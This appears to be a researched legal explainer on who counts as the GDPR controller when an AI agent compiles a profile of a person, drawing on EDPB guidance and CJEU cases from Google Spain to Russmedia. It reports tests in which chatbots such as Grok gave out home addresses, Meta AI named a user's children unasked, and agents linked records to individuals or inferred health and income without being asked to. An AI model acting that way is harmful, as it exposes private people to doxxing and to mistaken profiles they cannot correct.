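# Who is the data controller when a general-purpose AI compiles a profile of a person

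## How an AI agent compiles a profile and who takes part

The controller is whoever decides why and how to use personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy statute, which has applied since May 2018. Most of the GDPR's duties fall on the controller, including having a lawful ground for using the data, telling people about the use, correcting errors and answering objections. The controller of a hospital's patient files or a shop's customer list is usually obvious, but is far harder to identify when someone types a person's name into a general-purpose AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok, and the assistant searches the web and writes an account of that person's life. The user chooses the person, the company that runs the assistant makes most of the other choices, and other companies supply the search engine, the databases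 and sometimes the model.

Article 4 of the GDPR defines the key terms. Personal data means any information that relates to an identified or identifiable living person, including a home address, a half-marathon time, a photograph or a mistaken guess at somebody's income. Information that has been published is still personal data. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025), a paper on what chatbots do to the web, treats the belief that anyone may do as they like with personal details found online as a common mistake. Processing covers nearly everything one can do with personal data, including collecting, consulting, combining, storing and disclosing it.

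Under the GDPR, the controller is the person or body that, alone or with others, determines the purposes and means of the processing. Two or more that do this together are joint controllers. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf and on its instructions, as a payroll firm does for an employer. The person the data are about is the "data subject", though "profiled person" is clearer when the data form a written account of one individual.

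### Three cases

People can ask an AI assistant to "find out all you can about this person" in very different settings. In the private case, someone enters a new neighbour's name and street into a consumer chatbot that can search the web. In the company case, a recruitment firm with a business subscription has an assistant research an applicant before an interview. In the self-hosted case, a hobbyist downloads an open-weight model (one whose developer has released the trained parameters for anyone to run) and connects it to a search tool on a home computer.

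Several companies may help produce the answer. The assistant provider runs the service and chooses its tools, filters and storage. The model developer trained the model, and for the big consumer chatbots it is also the assistant provider. Tool providers operate the search engines, browsers, connectors and databases that the assistant calls. The recruitment firm is a deploying organisation, meaning it uses somebody else's assistant for its own work.

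| | Private case | Company case | Self-hosted case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the person | The user | The recruitment firm | The hobbyist |
| Trains the model | Usually the assistant provider | The assistant provider or another developer | An outside developer with no part in the search |
| Sets tools, filters and search limits | The assistant provider | The assistant provider, with some settings open to the firm | The hobbyist |
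| Answers the searches | The assistant provider's search supplier | The same, plus any database the firm connects | A search service of the hobbyist's choosing |
| Holds the finished profile | The assistant provider, in the user's account | The assistant provider and the firm | The hobbyist |

### From request to profile

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as a search, and the program carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. *Deep Research of Deep Research* (2026) describes commercial agents that plan, search the web, analyse hundreds of sources and write a report with citations in minutes, where a person would need days.

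The user contributes little to the planning. A request for "all you can" doesn't specify whether to include old court cases, children, hobbies or house prices, so the model selects what to include. How it selects depends on the model developer's training and on standing instructions that the assistant provider writes and the user does not normally see. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents AutoProfiler, a research system that completes a profile without human intervention. One agent chooses each step, while others collect posts, extract personal details and reconcile contradictions.

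Sometimes the product suggests whom to profile. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information*, reported that a mother in Utah posted a video of herself singing in the car with one of her daughters, and Meta's AI displayed a ready-made question beside it about who the child was. When the mother tapped the question, the AI named both daughters, apparently by matching her page with years of posts by grandparents and other relatives. It then suggested more questions, including one about the girls' ages.

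The agent then writes its search queries. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026), a security paper, lists the user's question, the conversation so far, the agent's memory of the task and the pages it has already retrieved as the things that shape them. The tenth query therefore depends on what the ninth returned, and nobody chose it beforehand. Every query that contains the neighbour's name also discloses that name to the tool provider, and the websites that the agent visits may be able to observe some of its choices. The same applies in the self-hosted case, where the hobbyist might assume that no data leaves the house.

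The agent can fetch only what others have made available, and they have never heard of the request. They may include an employer with a staff page, a running club that posts its results, a court, a relative, or a data broker that sells address records. The search company's ranking determines which of these sources appear first. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that put names to anonymous accounts, but could not separate the model's contribution from the search engine's because commercial web search is opaque. A regulator who wanted to divide responsibility between the AI company and the search company would have the same difficulty.

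An agent that mixes up the records of two people with the same name produces a profile that fits neither. *Agentic Framework for Political Biography Extraction* (2026) describes an agent that researched a Greek diplomat who shares his name with a physicist. In 20 rounds of searching, the agent found 245 results and kept 25, none of them about the physicist, by checking details such as birthplace, legal training and career dates. Banks have the same problem when they check customers against news of crime, and *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (2026) also leaves the matching to a language model. *mimeo* (2026), a tool that compiles a named expert's public talks and writings, instead has the user choose when a name is ambiguous, and stops if no user is present. Whoever designs the assistant decides whether the user makes this choice.

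Once the records are sorted, the model can infer facts that appear in none of them. Du and colleagues give the example of a Reddit user who hinted at his height by worrying about whether he would fit into a Miata, a compact sports car.

Some links in the finished text may be invented, even though it looks like a researched document. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that 10.7% of the web addresses given by deep research agents were invented, compared with 4.8% for models with ordinary search. Of the two agents tested, Google's had a rate of 13.3% and OpenAI's 3.5%, so the rate depends a good deal on how a company builds its product.

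Design decisions also partly determine who can read the profile. A chatbot normally answers one user, but Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, also replies in public on the social network X. Wilkins's *Grok Appears to Have Doxxed Dave Portnoy's Home Address* describes a user who liked the mailbox in a photograph and asked where it was. Grok replied with what seemed to be the home address of Portnoy, an internet personality, and X's counter later showed more than 1.3 million views.

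Last, the profile is stored. A consumer chatbot typically keeps the conversation in the user's history and the provider's logs, and a memory feature can carry facts from it into later chats. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten social platforms with built-in language models and examined recent data leaks. In some of those leaks, compiled profiles, including phone numbers, still existed after the original posts were gone. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found that third-party tracking scripts on some chat sites can read a conversation's title and in some cases the prompt, so a title containing the neighbour's name would disclose it to the tracking company. The recruitment firm will probably copy the text into its applicant records, creating a second copy with its own retention period. Of these users, only the hobbyist has sole control over how long the profile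 is kept.

### When a compiled profile is "profiling"

All of this is profiling in the everyday sense, but the definition in Article 4(4) of the GDPR is narrower. It covers automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, in particular to analyse or predict work performance, economic situation, health, preferences, interests, reliability, behaviour, location or movements. An agent's work is always automated and, in these cases, involves personal data, so it counts as profiling under the GDPR if it evaluates personal aspects of the person.

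When a user asks for someone's address and the assistant copies it from a people-search site, the assistant collects and discloses a fact without evaluating the person. The same is true when it copies a list of past jobs from a staff page. Both are still processing, so there is still a controller with duties towards the person, but the rules specific to profiling do not apply.

A company's request will nearly always involve evaluation, because a recruiter wants to know how the applicant would perform. A private user who asks where a neighbour used to work is asking for collection, while one who asks whether the neighbour is reliable is asking for evaluation. If the user simply asks for everything, whether the result is an evaluation may depend on what the model adds. One volunteer in the research by Chen and colleagues had posted about cafés and restaurants in two cities. From the pattern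 of these posts, the agent inferred a weekly commute, the location of the family home and an income bracket. The volunteer confirmed all three, none of which appeared in any single source. Movements, location and economic situation are all on the GDPR's list. Software that sorts a person into a wealth bracket is probably evaluating them, even if the user only asked for information. If "to evaluate" implies an aim that the user lacked, attention moves to whoever built the software to do the sorting.

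*Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example of evaluation. The researchers gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, only the usernames of 1,384 people on X who had earlier answered a survey, and had the models assign each person an age group, a gender, a social class and a political leaning. Accuracy was above 50% on everything except o3's guesses about politics. The results for class and politics are less impressive than they sound, because the researchers had merged three middle categories into one, so a guess of "middle" would often be right. In a smaller test with dummy accounts, the models answered even when X had suspended the account and only a name and picture remained. Under the legal definition, predicting somebody's politics from a name and a picture is an evaluation whether or not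 the prediction is correct.

### What tests have found

In December 2025, Harrison Dupré's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* reported a test by the news site Futurism. It gave the free web version of Grok the names of 33 people who are not public figures, with prompts as short as a name and the word "address". Ten queries immediately returned a correct, current home address. Seven returned a former address, four returned a correct work address, and a dozen returned details of somebody else, often in a list of people with similar names. Grok refused outright once. (The counts come to 34, so one name presumably falls into two categories.) The answers often also included phone numbers, email addresses, and relatives with their addresses, although the user had asked only for the person's address.

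ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all declined comparable prompts from Futurism. In *Dear Chatbots*, an analysis for the American privacy group EPIC, Sherman (2026) tried those three and Meta AI in January 2026, and all four refused at first. But Sherman asked for "someone's" address without naming anyone, so the test shows how the products respond to the topic, not what they would have found about a real person. When Sherman then asked where else to look, Gemini named four people-search sites. ChatGPT described such services in general terms and named them only after a further request. Sherman also points out that Futurism's screenshots list a data broker as the source of some of the home addresses that Grok gave out.

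Which chatbots refuse changes over time. A few months later, in *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, Novak (2026) asked five chatbots for his own phone number. This time ChatGPT gave him one that was several years out of date, along with an old address. Both apparently came from a PDF of a public-records request he had filed in 2016. When he pressed for another number, ChatGPT gave him one belonging to a different Matt Novak. Grok, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity refused. A test with one man's phone number proves little about any product, but Grok and ChatGPT had more or less reversed their behavior within half a year, which suggests that a company's settings matter at least as much as what is available on the web.

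Chen and colleagues come closest to showing how complete a profile an agent can build when it does comply. They gave their own system the names and main affiliations of 30 computer scientists, who had consented, and checked every resulting fact by hand. Running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system found about 96 facts per person, 93% of them correct, for under three dollars. Human analysts found about 15, all correct, in 18 minutes per person. The Gemini version took slightly longer than the analysts, but a version running on OpenAI's GPT-4o found 70 facts, 92% of them correct, in five minutes.

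Computer scientists leave unusually rich public records, so Chen and colleagues ran a second test, on GPT-4.1, with 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations, who checked the findings about themselves. The test produced 68 facts per person in six minutes, 92% of them correct. Half of the main participants were scholars, and the researchers regard the exposure they measured as a likely upper bound.

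Those figures are for purpose-built software. Off-the-shelf assistants with web search did much worse. None of them refused, but they returned between three and 17 facts per person, with accuracy ranging from 2% to 92%. So the neighbour in the private case might get a short account that is partly wrong or mostly right, depending on the product. The most telling evidence about who is in charge is that Gemini 2.5 Pro refused every request in Google's own deep research product but only about 3% in the researchers' system. The closest match to the self-hosted case is Qwen3 Coder, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which found 19 facts per person in the researchers' system, 78% of them correct. All these models date from 2024 or 2025. Newer ones are better at long searches, though providers may also have made them more likely to refuse.

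Du and colleagues ran AutoProfiler on 250 pseudonymous Reddit users, using only their posts and comments, an average of 857 per user. It extracted about 86 attributes per user, including health conditions and relationships. Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 1,000 attributes and agreed with every one the system had marked as high confidence. However, they could only compare the attributes with the posts, and the Reddit users had no chance to correct errors.

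Agents can also work out who wrote anonymous text, so a profile of a named neighbour may come to include accounts that the neighbour had kept separate. Lermen and colleagues removed the identifying details of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their own LinkedIn pages, then had an agent try to identify them. It named 226 (67%) correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest, at a cost of one to four dollars per person. The researchers acknowledge that people who link their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide their identity. Redacted interviews with scientists, published by the AI company Anthropic, were a harder test. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked six of 24 interviews to specific scientific works, and Lermen and colleagues named nine of 33 interviewees, though nobody can fully confirm those matches.

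*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) revisits two older privacy failures. Given two slightly altered film ratings per person from a Netflix dataset, an agent running on GPT-5 picked the right record out of 1,000 in 79% of cases. The classical matching method succeeded in 56% to 60% of cases, and an agent running on Claude 4.5 in 53%. From 40 search histories that the internet company AOL had released in 2006, an agent with web access produced ten names that the researchers could corroborate. The researchers also tested whether an agent would identify people without being asked to. In 20 constructed cases where the task was an ordinary analysis, Claude 4.5 linked the records to the right individual in 16.

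It is uncertain whether an assistant provider can prevent this by instruction. In cases constructed by Ko and colleagues, a privacy-minded standing instruction suppressed the linking but made the work somewhat worse. In tests by Chen and colleagues, an instruction to refuse privacy-related tasks blocked almost nothing.

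## How European law decides who the controller is

Who is responsible for an AI-written profile depends on the definition of a controller in Article 4(7) of the GDPR. The European Data Protection Board, whose members include the EU's national data protection authorities, explains that definition at length in *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021). The guidelines do not bind judges, but the authorities behind them also decide whom to investigate and fine.

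### Article 4(7), phrase by phrase

Under the definition, a controller can be an individual, a company, a public authority or any other kind of organisation, so both the hobbyist and the recruitment firm could be one. When a recruiter looks up an applicant as part of the job, the firm is normally the controller, not the recruiter. That may change if the recruiter uses the firm's subscription to look up an ex-partner, because the firm never authorised that private purpose. The definition does not include AI agents. In *Using AI and responsibility for data privacy*, the law firm CMS points out that no AI system can be a controller, however capable it is, yet there must always be at least one controller when an AI processes personal data. An agent's decisions therefore have to count as those of some person or organisation.

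The controller is whoever "determines" the processing. Sometimes a statute settles who that is, either by naming a controller or by giving a public body a task, such as paying welfare benefits, that it cannot carry out without personal data. No statute does this in the three cases here, so the answer depends on who had influence over the processing in practice. The Board suggests asking why the processing is taking place and who decided that it should.

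The definition says "alone or jointly with others", so a company can be a controller without making every decision. But it must help decide both "the purposes and means". A processor may decide some of the means but not the purposes.

The last phrase of the definition, "of the processing of personal data", ties control to particular operations. A company may control a whole chain of them or only one stage. It can also be a controller if it never meant to handle personal data, or wrongly concluded that it doesn't. An assistant provider therefore can't avoid being a controller just by saying that it built its search tool for general web searches and not for looking people up.

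### Contracts and essential means

Business subscriptions to AI services usually come with a contract that names the provider as a processor. The Board treats such a contract as evidence, and an authority can follow it if there is no reason to doubt that it matches the facts. But a party that decides why and how to use the data is a controller whatever the contract says, since companies could otherwise choose for themselves who is responsible.

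A customer with no power to negotiate can still be the controller. In the Board's example, a business stores its customer records with a large cloud storage company that offers a standard service on fixed terms. The business is the controller because it chose the service for its own purposes, and the storage company is a processor as long as it does nothing else with the records. The Board adds that the provider must describe the service in detail and the customer must actively approve how the processing works. A recruitment firm can approve a service that searches the web, but it can't approve the list of sources, because that list doesn't exist until the agent has searched.

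Both sides usually decide something about the means, so the Board distinguishes essential from non-essential means. Essential means are the choices only a controller may make: which data to use, about whom, for how long, and who may see them. Non-essential means are practical matters such as the choice of software or security details.

Two of the Board's examples show the difference between a processor and a controller. An employer tells its payroll firm whom to pay, how much, by what date and how long to keep the data. The payroll firm is a processor, even though it chooses its own software. An accounting firm that audits the same employer without detailed instructions is a controller, because it decides for itself which data it needs, about which people, and how long to keep them. An AI assistant resembles the payroll firm in that the recruitment firm names the applicant, as the employer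 names its staff, but it resembles the accounting firm in that it determines which data it needs.

### What the Court of Justice added

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has the final say on what the GDPR means. It has read "controller" broadly since *Google Spain* (2014), where it applied the term to a search engine. In four later judgments, the Court explained how far control can extend beyond the company that holds the data. The first three concern the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced, but the Board regards them as still valid because the concept of a controller has not changed.

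*Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018) was about a German education company with a fan page on Facebook. Facebook collected data about the page's visitors through cookies and gave the company anonymous statistics. The data protection authority of Schleswig-Holstein ordered the company to deactivate the page. The Court held that the company was a joint controller with Facebook. According to the Court's press release, quoted in IPPT's *The administrator of a fan page on Facebook is jointly responsible* (2018), the company helped to determine the purposes and means of the processing by setting parameters, such as its target audience. It could also ask for trends in visitors' age, sex, relationships, occupations and shopping habits. Using Facebook's platform did not excuse the company. It was a joint controller even though it received only anonymous statistics, because joint controllers don't all need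 access to the personal data. By the same reasoning, a recruitment firm could be a controller of search results that it never sees.

A month later the Court went further in a case about Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland, who took notes on the people they met while preaching from door to door. The notes included names, addresses, religious beliefs and family circumstances, and the people described in them did not know about them. The religious community said that it did not require its members to take notes and did not know what the notes contained or who had taken them. The members chose what to write down and what to do with the notes.

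In *Tietosuojavaltuutettu v Jehovan todistajat* (2018), the Court held that the evidence supported treating the Jehovah's Witnesses community as a joint controller with its members, who took notes about people they visited while preaching door to door. The community organised and encouraged the preaching, allocated areas to the preachers, and knew in general terms that they collected data. The notes served its aim of spreading the faith. The Court did not require written instructions from the community, and it rejected the argument that the note-taking was a purely personal activity exempt from data protection law.

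According to the judgment, a person may be a controller who "exerts influence over the processing of personal data, for his own purposes", and so takes part in determining the purposes and means. It is easy to show that an assistant provider exerts influence, since its design choices affect every search, but harder to show that it does so for its own purposes, because it may have no interest in the applicant beyond its subscription fee.

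The law firm Kingsley Napley, in *Joint data controllers* (2018), called the Court's approach in these two cases "maximalist" and probably counter-intuitive to many people, since an organisation could now be a controller of data it had no right to see. The Court reasoned that only a broad definition gives people effective and complete protection. It softened the consequences by holding that joint controllers are not necessarily equally responsible, because they may be involved at different stages and to different degrees.

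*Fashion ID* (2019) limited joint control to specific operations. Fashion ID, a German online clothes shop, had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, and the button sent visitors' data to Facebook. The barristers' chambers 5RB explains in its summary of *Fashion ID GmbH Co KG v Verbraucherzentrale NRW eV* that the shop had "decisive influence" because Facebook could not have received these data if the shop had not installed the button. The CJEU found that the collection and transmission served the economic interests of both companies, since the shop wanted publicity for its goods and Facebook wanted data for its own business. They were joint controllers for those two operations. The shop was not a controller for what Facebook did with the data afterwards, because it did not decide why or how Facebook did it.

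CMS expects joint control between a user and an AI provider to be rare because it thinks both would have to want the same result. That test is stricter than the case law, which treated the shop and Facebook as joint controllers even though they had different aims. In Guidelines 07/2020, the Board also accepts closely linked or complementary purposes, though it does not count a mere fee for services as a purpose.

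In *IAB Europe* (2024), the alleged controller was an association for the online advertising industry that wrote rules for others to follow. IAB Europe's framework records whether internet users agree to tracking and turns each user's choices into a string of characters that advertising companies can read. *Roles and responsibilities of data controllers and data processors* (Belleflamme, 2025) summarises the Court's holding that IAB Europe was a joint controller with its members even though it did not process the data directly. Its purpose was to promote the sale of advertising space, and its means were the framework, which every member had to use. As in *Fashion ID*, its control did not automatically extend to what members or others did with the data later. A Belgian appeal court upheld the fine against IAB Europe in May 2025.

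An assistant provider's standing instructions resemble IAB Europe's framework because they govern every search on the service, including searches for people the provider has never heard of. But the provider also runs the searches on its own systems, so it is more directly involved in processing the data than IAB Europe was.

### When a processor becomes a controller

Under Article 28(10), a processor that breaks the GDPR by determining the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing. The Board gives the example of a marketing company that advertises to a client's customers and also uses the customer list to develop its own business. Although the company is named as a processor in the contract, it is a controller for the second use, which infringes the GDPR.

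An assistant provider would be in the same position if its contract allowed it only to answer the recruitment firm's questions but it also trained a new model on the profiles. Some contracts let the provider reuse what customers enter and receive. CMS regards such a provider as a controller for the reuse, but lawyers disagree about whether it also becomes the controller for the original answers. Some argue that a company can't be both controller and processor, while others would divide the roles by purpose. The wording of Article 28(10) favours dividing them, since the processor becomes a controller only "in respect of that processing". The Board also accepts that one company can be a processor for some operations and a controller for others.

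Article 28(10) is harder to apply when a provider has no purpose of its own but its agent chooses the essential means. The Board reserves those choices to controllers, so the provider is doing more than a processor may. But Article 28(10) refers to purposes and means together, and the recruitment firm still sets the purpose, so the provider would not qualify as a controller either.

The firm may also be responsible for processing it doesn't carry out itself. In a 2023 case that Belleflamme also describes, Lithuania's public health centre had asked a company to build a Covid-tracking app and supplied design information and questions. The centre neither ran the app nor hosted its data, but the CJEU held that it could still be a controller because the app served its objective and followed its instructions. A controller may also be fined for what a processor does on its behalf, unless the processor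 acted for its own purposes or in a way incompatible with their arrangement. If an agent collected an applicant's medical history unasked, the firm would presumably argue that this was incompatible with what it had ordered, but that argument would be weak if the firm had asked the agent to find out everything.

### The company case, operation by operation

*Fashion ID* requires the controller to be identified separately for each operation. The table below assumes that a recruiter asks the assistant for whatever it can find about an applicant, and that the contract lets the provider use the data only to supply the service. The agent's choices are mentioned separately because the law does not yet attribute them to anyone.

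| Operation | Who chose the purpose | Who chose the essential means | What existing cases settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query: the request and the resulting search terms | The firm | The firm chose the person and the wording of the request; the agent wrote the search terms; the provider chose which search company receives them | The firm is a controller for its request |
| Retrieval: fetching web pages and records | The firm | The firm chose the person; the agent picked the sources, and so the data, from those the provider's tools can reach | The firm is very probably a controller; the provider's role is open |
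| Linking: deciding which records concern the applicant | The firm | The agent, unless the product asks the recruiter to choose | Open |
| Inference: deriving new facts | The firm, if it asked for an assessment; otherwise unclear | The agent, within the provider's filters | Open |
| Output: delivering and using the profile | The firm | The firm chose who reads it; the agent and the provider's filters determined what it contains | The firm is the controller for its use of the profile |
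| Storage: keeping the profile | The firm; the provider for any reuse of its own | The firm for its own records; whoever sets the retention period for the provider's copy | Settled once the facts about retention and reuse are known |

A recruitment firm's request for a profile is much like an email. The Board normally treats the sender of a message, not the company that transmits it, as the controller of the personal data in it. For the output, a close parallel is the Board's example of a headhunter. The headhunter matches an employer's vacancies with CVs from the employer and from its own database. The headhunter and the employer are joint controllers for finding candidates, while the headhunter alone controls its database and the employer alone controls the interviews and hiring that follow. On that view, a recruitment firm that rejects someone because of a profile is the controller for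 that use, whoever controlled the search.

The cloud example covers storage when the provider keeps the conversation only for the firm and deletes it on the firm's instructions. If the provider keeps a copy longer to improve its models, it is a controller for that copy.

None of the four judgments involved a tool that chose its own sources. The "Like" button was there to pass visitors' data to Facebook, and IAB Europe's framework prescribed how to record a user's choices. *Jehovan todistajat* is the closest case, because the preachers who collected the data also decided what to collect. But the preachers could be controllers themselves, and an AI agent cannot. When an agent opens a court record instead of a staff page, that choice has to be attributed to the firm, the provider or both.

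There is a good argument that the firm is the controller, because it asked for the search and knew in general terms what an agent does. General knowledge was enough in *Jehovan todistajat*, which concerned personal data collected by members of a religious community while preaching. The case also counts against the view, reported by CMS, that nobody can be the controller of a highly autonomous system without knowing in detail what it does. The firm could reply that the community organised the preaching, while the firm did nothing to organise the search beyond naming the applicant.

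The provider looks more like the accounting firm that decides which data it needs. In another of the Board's examples, a market research agency that collects and analyses consumer data by its own methods is the sole controller, even when a client asks it for the results. But that agency gathered its data before the client asked and gave the client only anonymous statistics, whereas the assistant starts searching because the firm using it asked, and gives that firm a profile of the person it named. The example therefore gives little support to treating the provider as the only controller, though it helps the argument that the provider is one of two.

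Linking also affects whose data the agent uses, which is on the Board's list of essential means. If the agent attaches a namesake's criminal conviction to the applicant, it has processed data about somebody the firm never asked about and may not know exists. The firm decides whose data the agent uses only if the product prompts the recruiter to specify which person they mean.

When an agent makes inferences about a person, even the purpose of the processing can be uncertain. A recruiter who asks how an applicant would cope with night shifts has chosen the purpose. But if the agent adds a guess about the applicant's health to a list of past jobs, neither the recruiter nor any employee of the provider decided to make that guess. The law firm Bristows suggests that the usual test may need a more policy-driven reading when agents make such decisions. In its view, courts and regulators tend to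 assign control to whoever is best placed to protect people, which will often be the company that built the agent, because it can change the product for every customer at once. Bristows also notes that the GDPR regulates the processing of personal data and not the development of tools for it, but a provider that runs the agent on its own servers does both.

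## The case that the company running the assistant is the controller

When a private individual asks for a profile, they supply a name, a street and a request for everything about the person. The assistant provider has already decided nearly everything else, including the tools, the standing instructions, the refusal rules, the format of the answer and how long the conversation stays on its servers. If the user were the only controller, the GDPR's duties would fall on the party who knows least about how the profile was compiled.

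The Board's list of essential means also supports treating the provider as the controller. The user decides whom the profile is about. The provider decides how long to keep it and who can receive it, since the same answer may appear in a private chat or in a public reply on X. The agent picks the data, within limits that only the provider can change. The provider can also restrict the user's choice of person by making its assistant refuse to look up people who aren't public figures. Google's research product, for example, refused all the requests that Chen and colleagues made, although the same model answered most of them in the researchers' software.

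A controller must help determine the purposes of the processing as well as the means. The best authority for saying that a company has its own purpose when other people search is the law on search engines.

### Google Spain

In March 2010 Mario Costeja González complained to the Spanish data protection authority that Google's results for his name included two pages of the newspaper *La Vanguardia* from early 1998. The pages announced a property auction to recover social security debts. By then the debt proceedings had been over for years. The authority upheld his complaint against Google but rejected his complaint against the newspaper, which had printed the notices on a ministry's orders to attract bidders.

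Google's court challenge led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Google Spain SL, Google Inc. v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014). Google argued that its search engine handled everything on the web without picking out personal data, and that the company neither knew of those data nor controlled them. The Greek government also thought search engines were generally just intermediaries.

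The Court disagreed. It held that finding, storing and arranging information is processing, even if the information is already public and the search engine treats personal data the same way as recipes and timetables. Google determined the purposes and means of that activity, so it was the controller. Google didn't control the newspaper's pages, but that didn't matter because the Court was concerned with what Google itself did with them.

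The Court treated Google's processing as separate from the newspaper's and additional to it. Someone who searches for a name gets "a structured overview" of what the web contains about that person, from which they can build a more or less detailed profile. The Court said that connecting those facts without a search engine would have been impossible or very difficult. An assistant provider therefore can't defend a profile by pointing out that every fact in it was lawfully online.

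Websites can ask search engines to leave certain pages out of their indexes. According to the judgment, this does not release the search company from responsibility, even if it means that the websites help to determine the means of processing. A provider whose agent respects such requests would also remain responsible. The Court's reasoning about control barely mentions the person who types the name, except as the recipient of the overview.

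### GC and Others

*Google Spain* left search engines with a practical problem. The GDPR prohibits processing "special categories" of data, such as health, religion, political opinions and sex life, unless an exception like explicit consent applies. A search engine indexes many pages containing such data and can't ask everyone mentioned on them for consent. If the prohibition applied to it as it does to a hospital or an employer, web search would be close to illegal.

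*GC and Others* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2019) arose after four people asked Google to remove links to pages about them and the French data protection authority declined to make it do so. One of the four had been convicted of sexual assaults on minors. France's highest administrative court asked whether the prohibition on processing sensitive personal data applied to search engines, given what they do and can do.

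The Court held that the prohibition applies to a search engine operator, but only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", as quoted in the European Law Blog's *GC & others vs CNIL and Google* (2019). De Conca (2019), in *GC et al v CNIL*, describes the operator as the controller of the processing that creates the list of results and the structured overview. In practice, the operator has to check a link when the person concerned asks for its removal, not before it indexes the page.

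This limits a search company's duties but does not stop it from being a controller, and the duties can be demanding. 5RB's *(1) GC (2) AF (3) BH (4) ED v CNIL* explains that an operator that refuses to remove links about outdated legal proceedings must still arrange its results so that links with current information come first and the overall picture reflects the current legal position. The Court thus expected a search company to take some responsibility for the impression its results give of a person, although it had written none of the pages.

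An assistant provider could invoke the same limit, but it has more power over the result than a search company does. A search engine can't check billions of pages for accuracy, whereas an assistant works from perhaps a few dozen, and the provider can have software compare the draft with those pages before the user sees it. It would be odd if the provider owed the profiled person less than Google does.

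### How far an assistant resembles a search engine

Anyone who searched Google for Costeja González had to open the links, work out which of them concerned him and draw conclusions. An assistant does this before the user sees anything. The Court worried that a list of links would enable people to build a profile, and that worry is greater when the product delivers a finished one.

An assistant researching a neighbour also selects which pages to open, whereas Google could argue that it indexed everything alike. The assistant's provider can also make it recognise requests about private individuals, as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude did when they declined Futurism's prompts for home addresses.

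An assistant can also make statements that no website ever published, for example by guessing wrongly at the neighbour's income or attributing a namesake's conviction to them. The subject of a false search result can usually complain to the publisher, but no publisher is responsible for the assistant's mistakes. The neighbour could complain only to the user, whose name they probably don't know, or to the provider.

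Other differences favour the provider. Google explored the web "automatically, constantly and systematically", and had the newspaper pages in its index before anyone searched for Costeja González. An assistant that fetches pages live may hold nothing about the neighbour until the user asks. The provider could argue that the user started the processing and that any index belongs to its search supplier. But the Court also counted retrieving and displaying data as processing, and a search engine lists results for a name only when somebody enters it.

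An assistant's user can have much more influence over the result than someone who types two words into a search box. They can tell it to concentrate on a neighbour's debts, leave out the children and arrange everything by date, and each instruction takes a decision away from the provider. The comparison with Google is therefore strongest when the user asks for "all you can", and weaker when the user directs the research over twenty messages.

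The analogy with *Google Spain* is even weaker when a company uses the assistant. Google did not index the web on behalf of a client, so the Court had no reason to consider whether Google was someone's processor. A recruitment firm does have a contract with the assistant's provider, and may have approved how the service works. *Google Spain* gives no guidance on how those facts affect the provider's role.

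The Court's concern was that any internet user who searched for the name could get the overview, and anyone with access to a consumer chatbot can likewise ask it about the same neighbour. A provider might also object that search results are public while a chat is private, but a results page appears on one person's screen at a time too.

### Russmedia

*Russmedia* concerned material supplied by a user, whereas Google had itself collected the material in both search engine cases. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest* (2026), an unidentified person placed an advertisement on publi24.ro, a Romanian online marketplace, on 1 August 2018. The advertisement falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia Digital, which owned the site, removed it less than an hour after she complained,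 but other websites had already copied it.

A Romanian court awarded the woman damages, but an appeal court overturned the award because it considered Russmedia only a host for other people's content. She appealed, and the next court referred the case to the CJEU, which decided on 2 December 2025 that Russmedia was a joint controller with the advertiser.

The Court started from the rule it had applied to the Jehovah's Witnesses, that a controller must influence the processing for its own purposes. It found such a purpose in Russmedia's terms of use, which allowed the company to use, distribute, modify and translate whatever users posted, and to pass it on to partners, without needing a valid reason. Russmedia was therefore not publishing the advertisement solely on the advertiser's behalf. The Court relied on the company's right to exploit the content and did not require proof that it had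 exploited this advertisement.

As for the means, Russmedia provided the marketplace and set the parameters for distributing advertisements. It could determine how they looked, how long they stayed online, which headings they appeared under and how the site classified them. Russmedia had not written the advertisement and had no part in the advertiser's malicious aim, but the Court held that this did not excuse it. By accepting anonymous advertisements, Russmedia had made it easier to publish someone's data without their consent.

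Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, notes that the Court departed from its Advocate General, who proposes a solution before the judges decide. She writes that it is unclear how many of these factors a company must meet to be a controller, though the Court seems to have listed them as alternatives, any one of which might be enough. Many other online services have similar terms, allow anonymous posts and earn money from advertising.

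Lawyers disagree about how much the case changed. Greenberg Traurig's *CJEU's Russmedia Decision Expands Platform Controller Duties Under GDPR* treats it as a combination of established principles rather than a new one. A commentary on LexBlog warns against overstating its value as a precedent, because the Court applied a broad idea of control to very specific facts, including Russmedia's unusual freedom to exploit what users posted. Woods's remark that terms granting such freedom are common makes that last point less persuasive.

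### The hosting exemption

Since 2000, EU law has protected companies that merely store what their users post. Under the e-Commerce Directive, such a host was generally not liable for illegal content it didn't know about, and member states could not require it to monitor everything. These rules are now in the Digital Services Act (DSA). Russmedia had acted within an hour, so it had good reason to rely on this protection.

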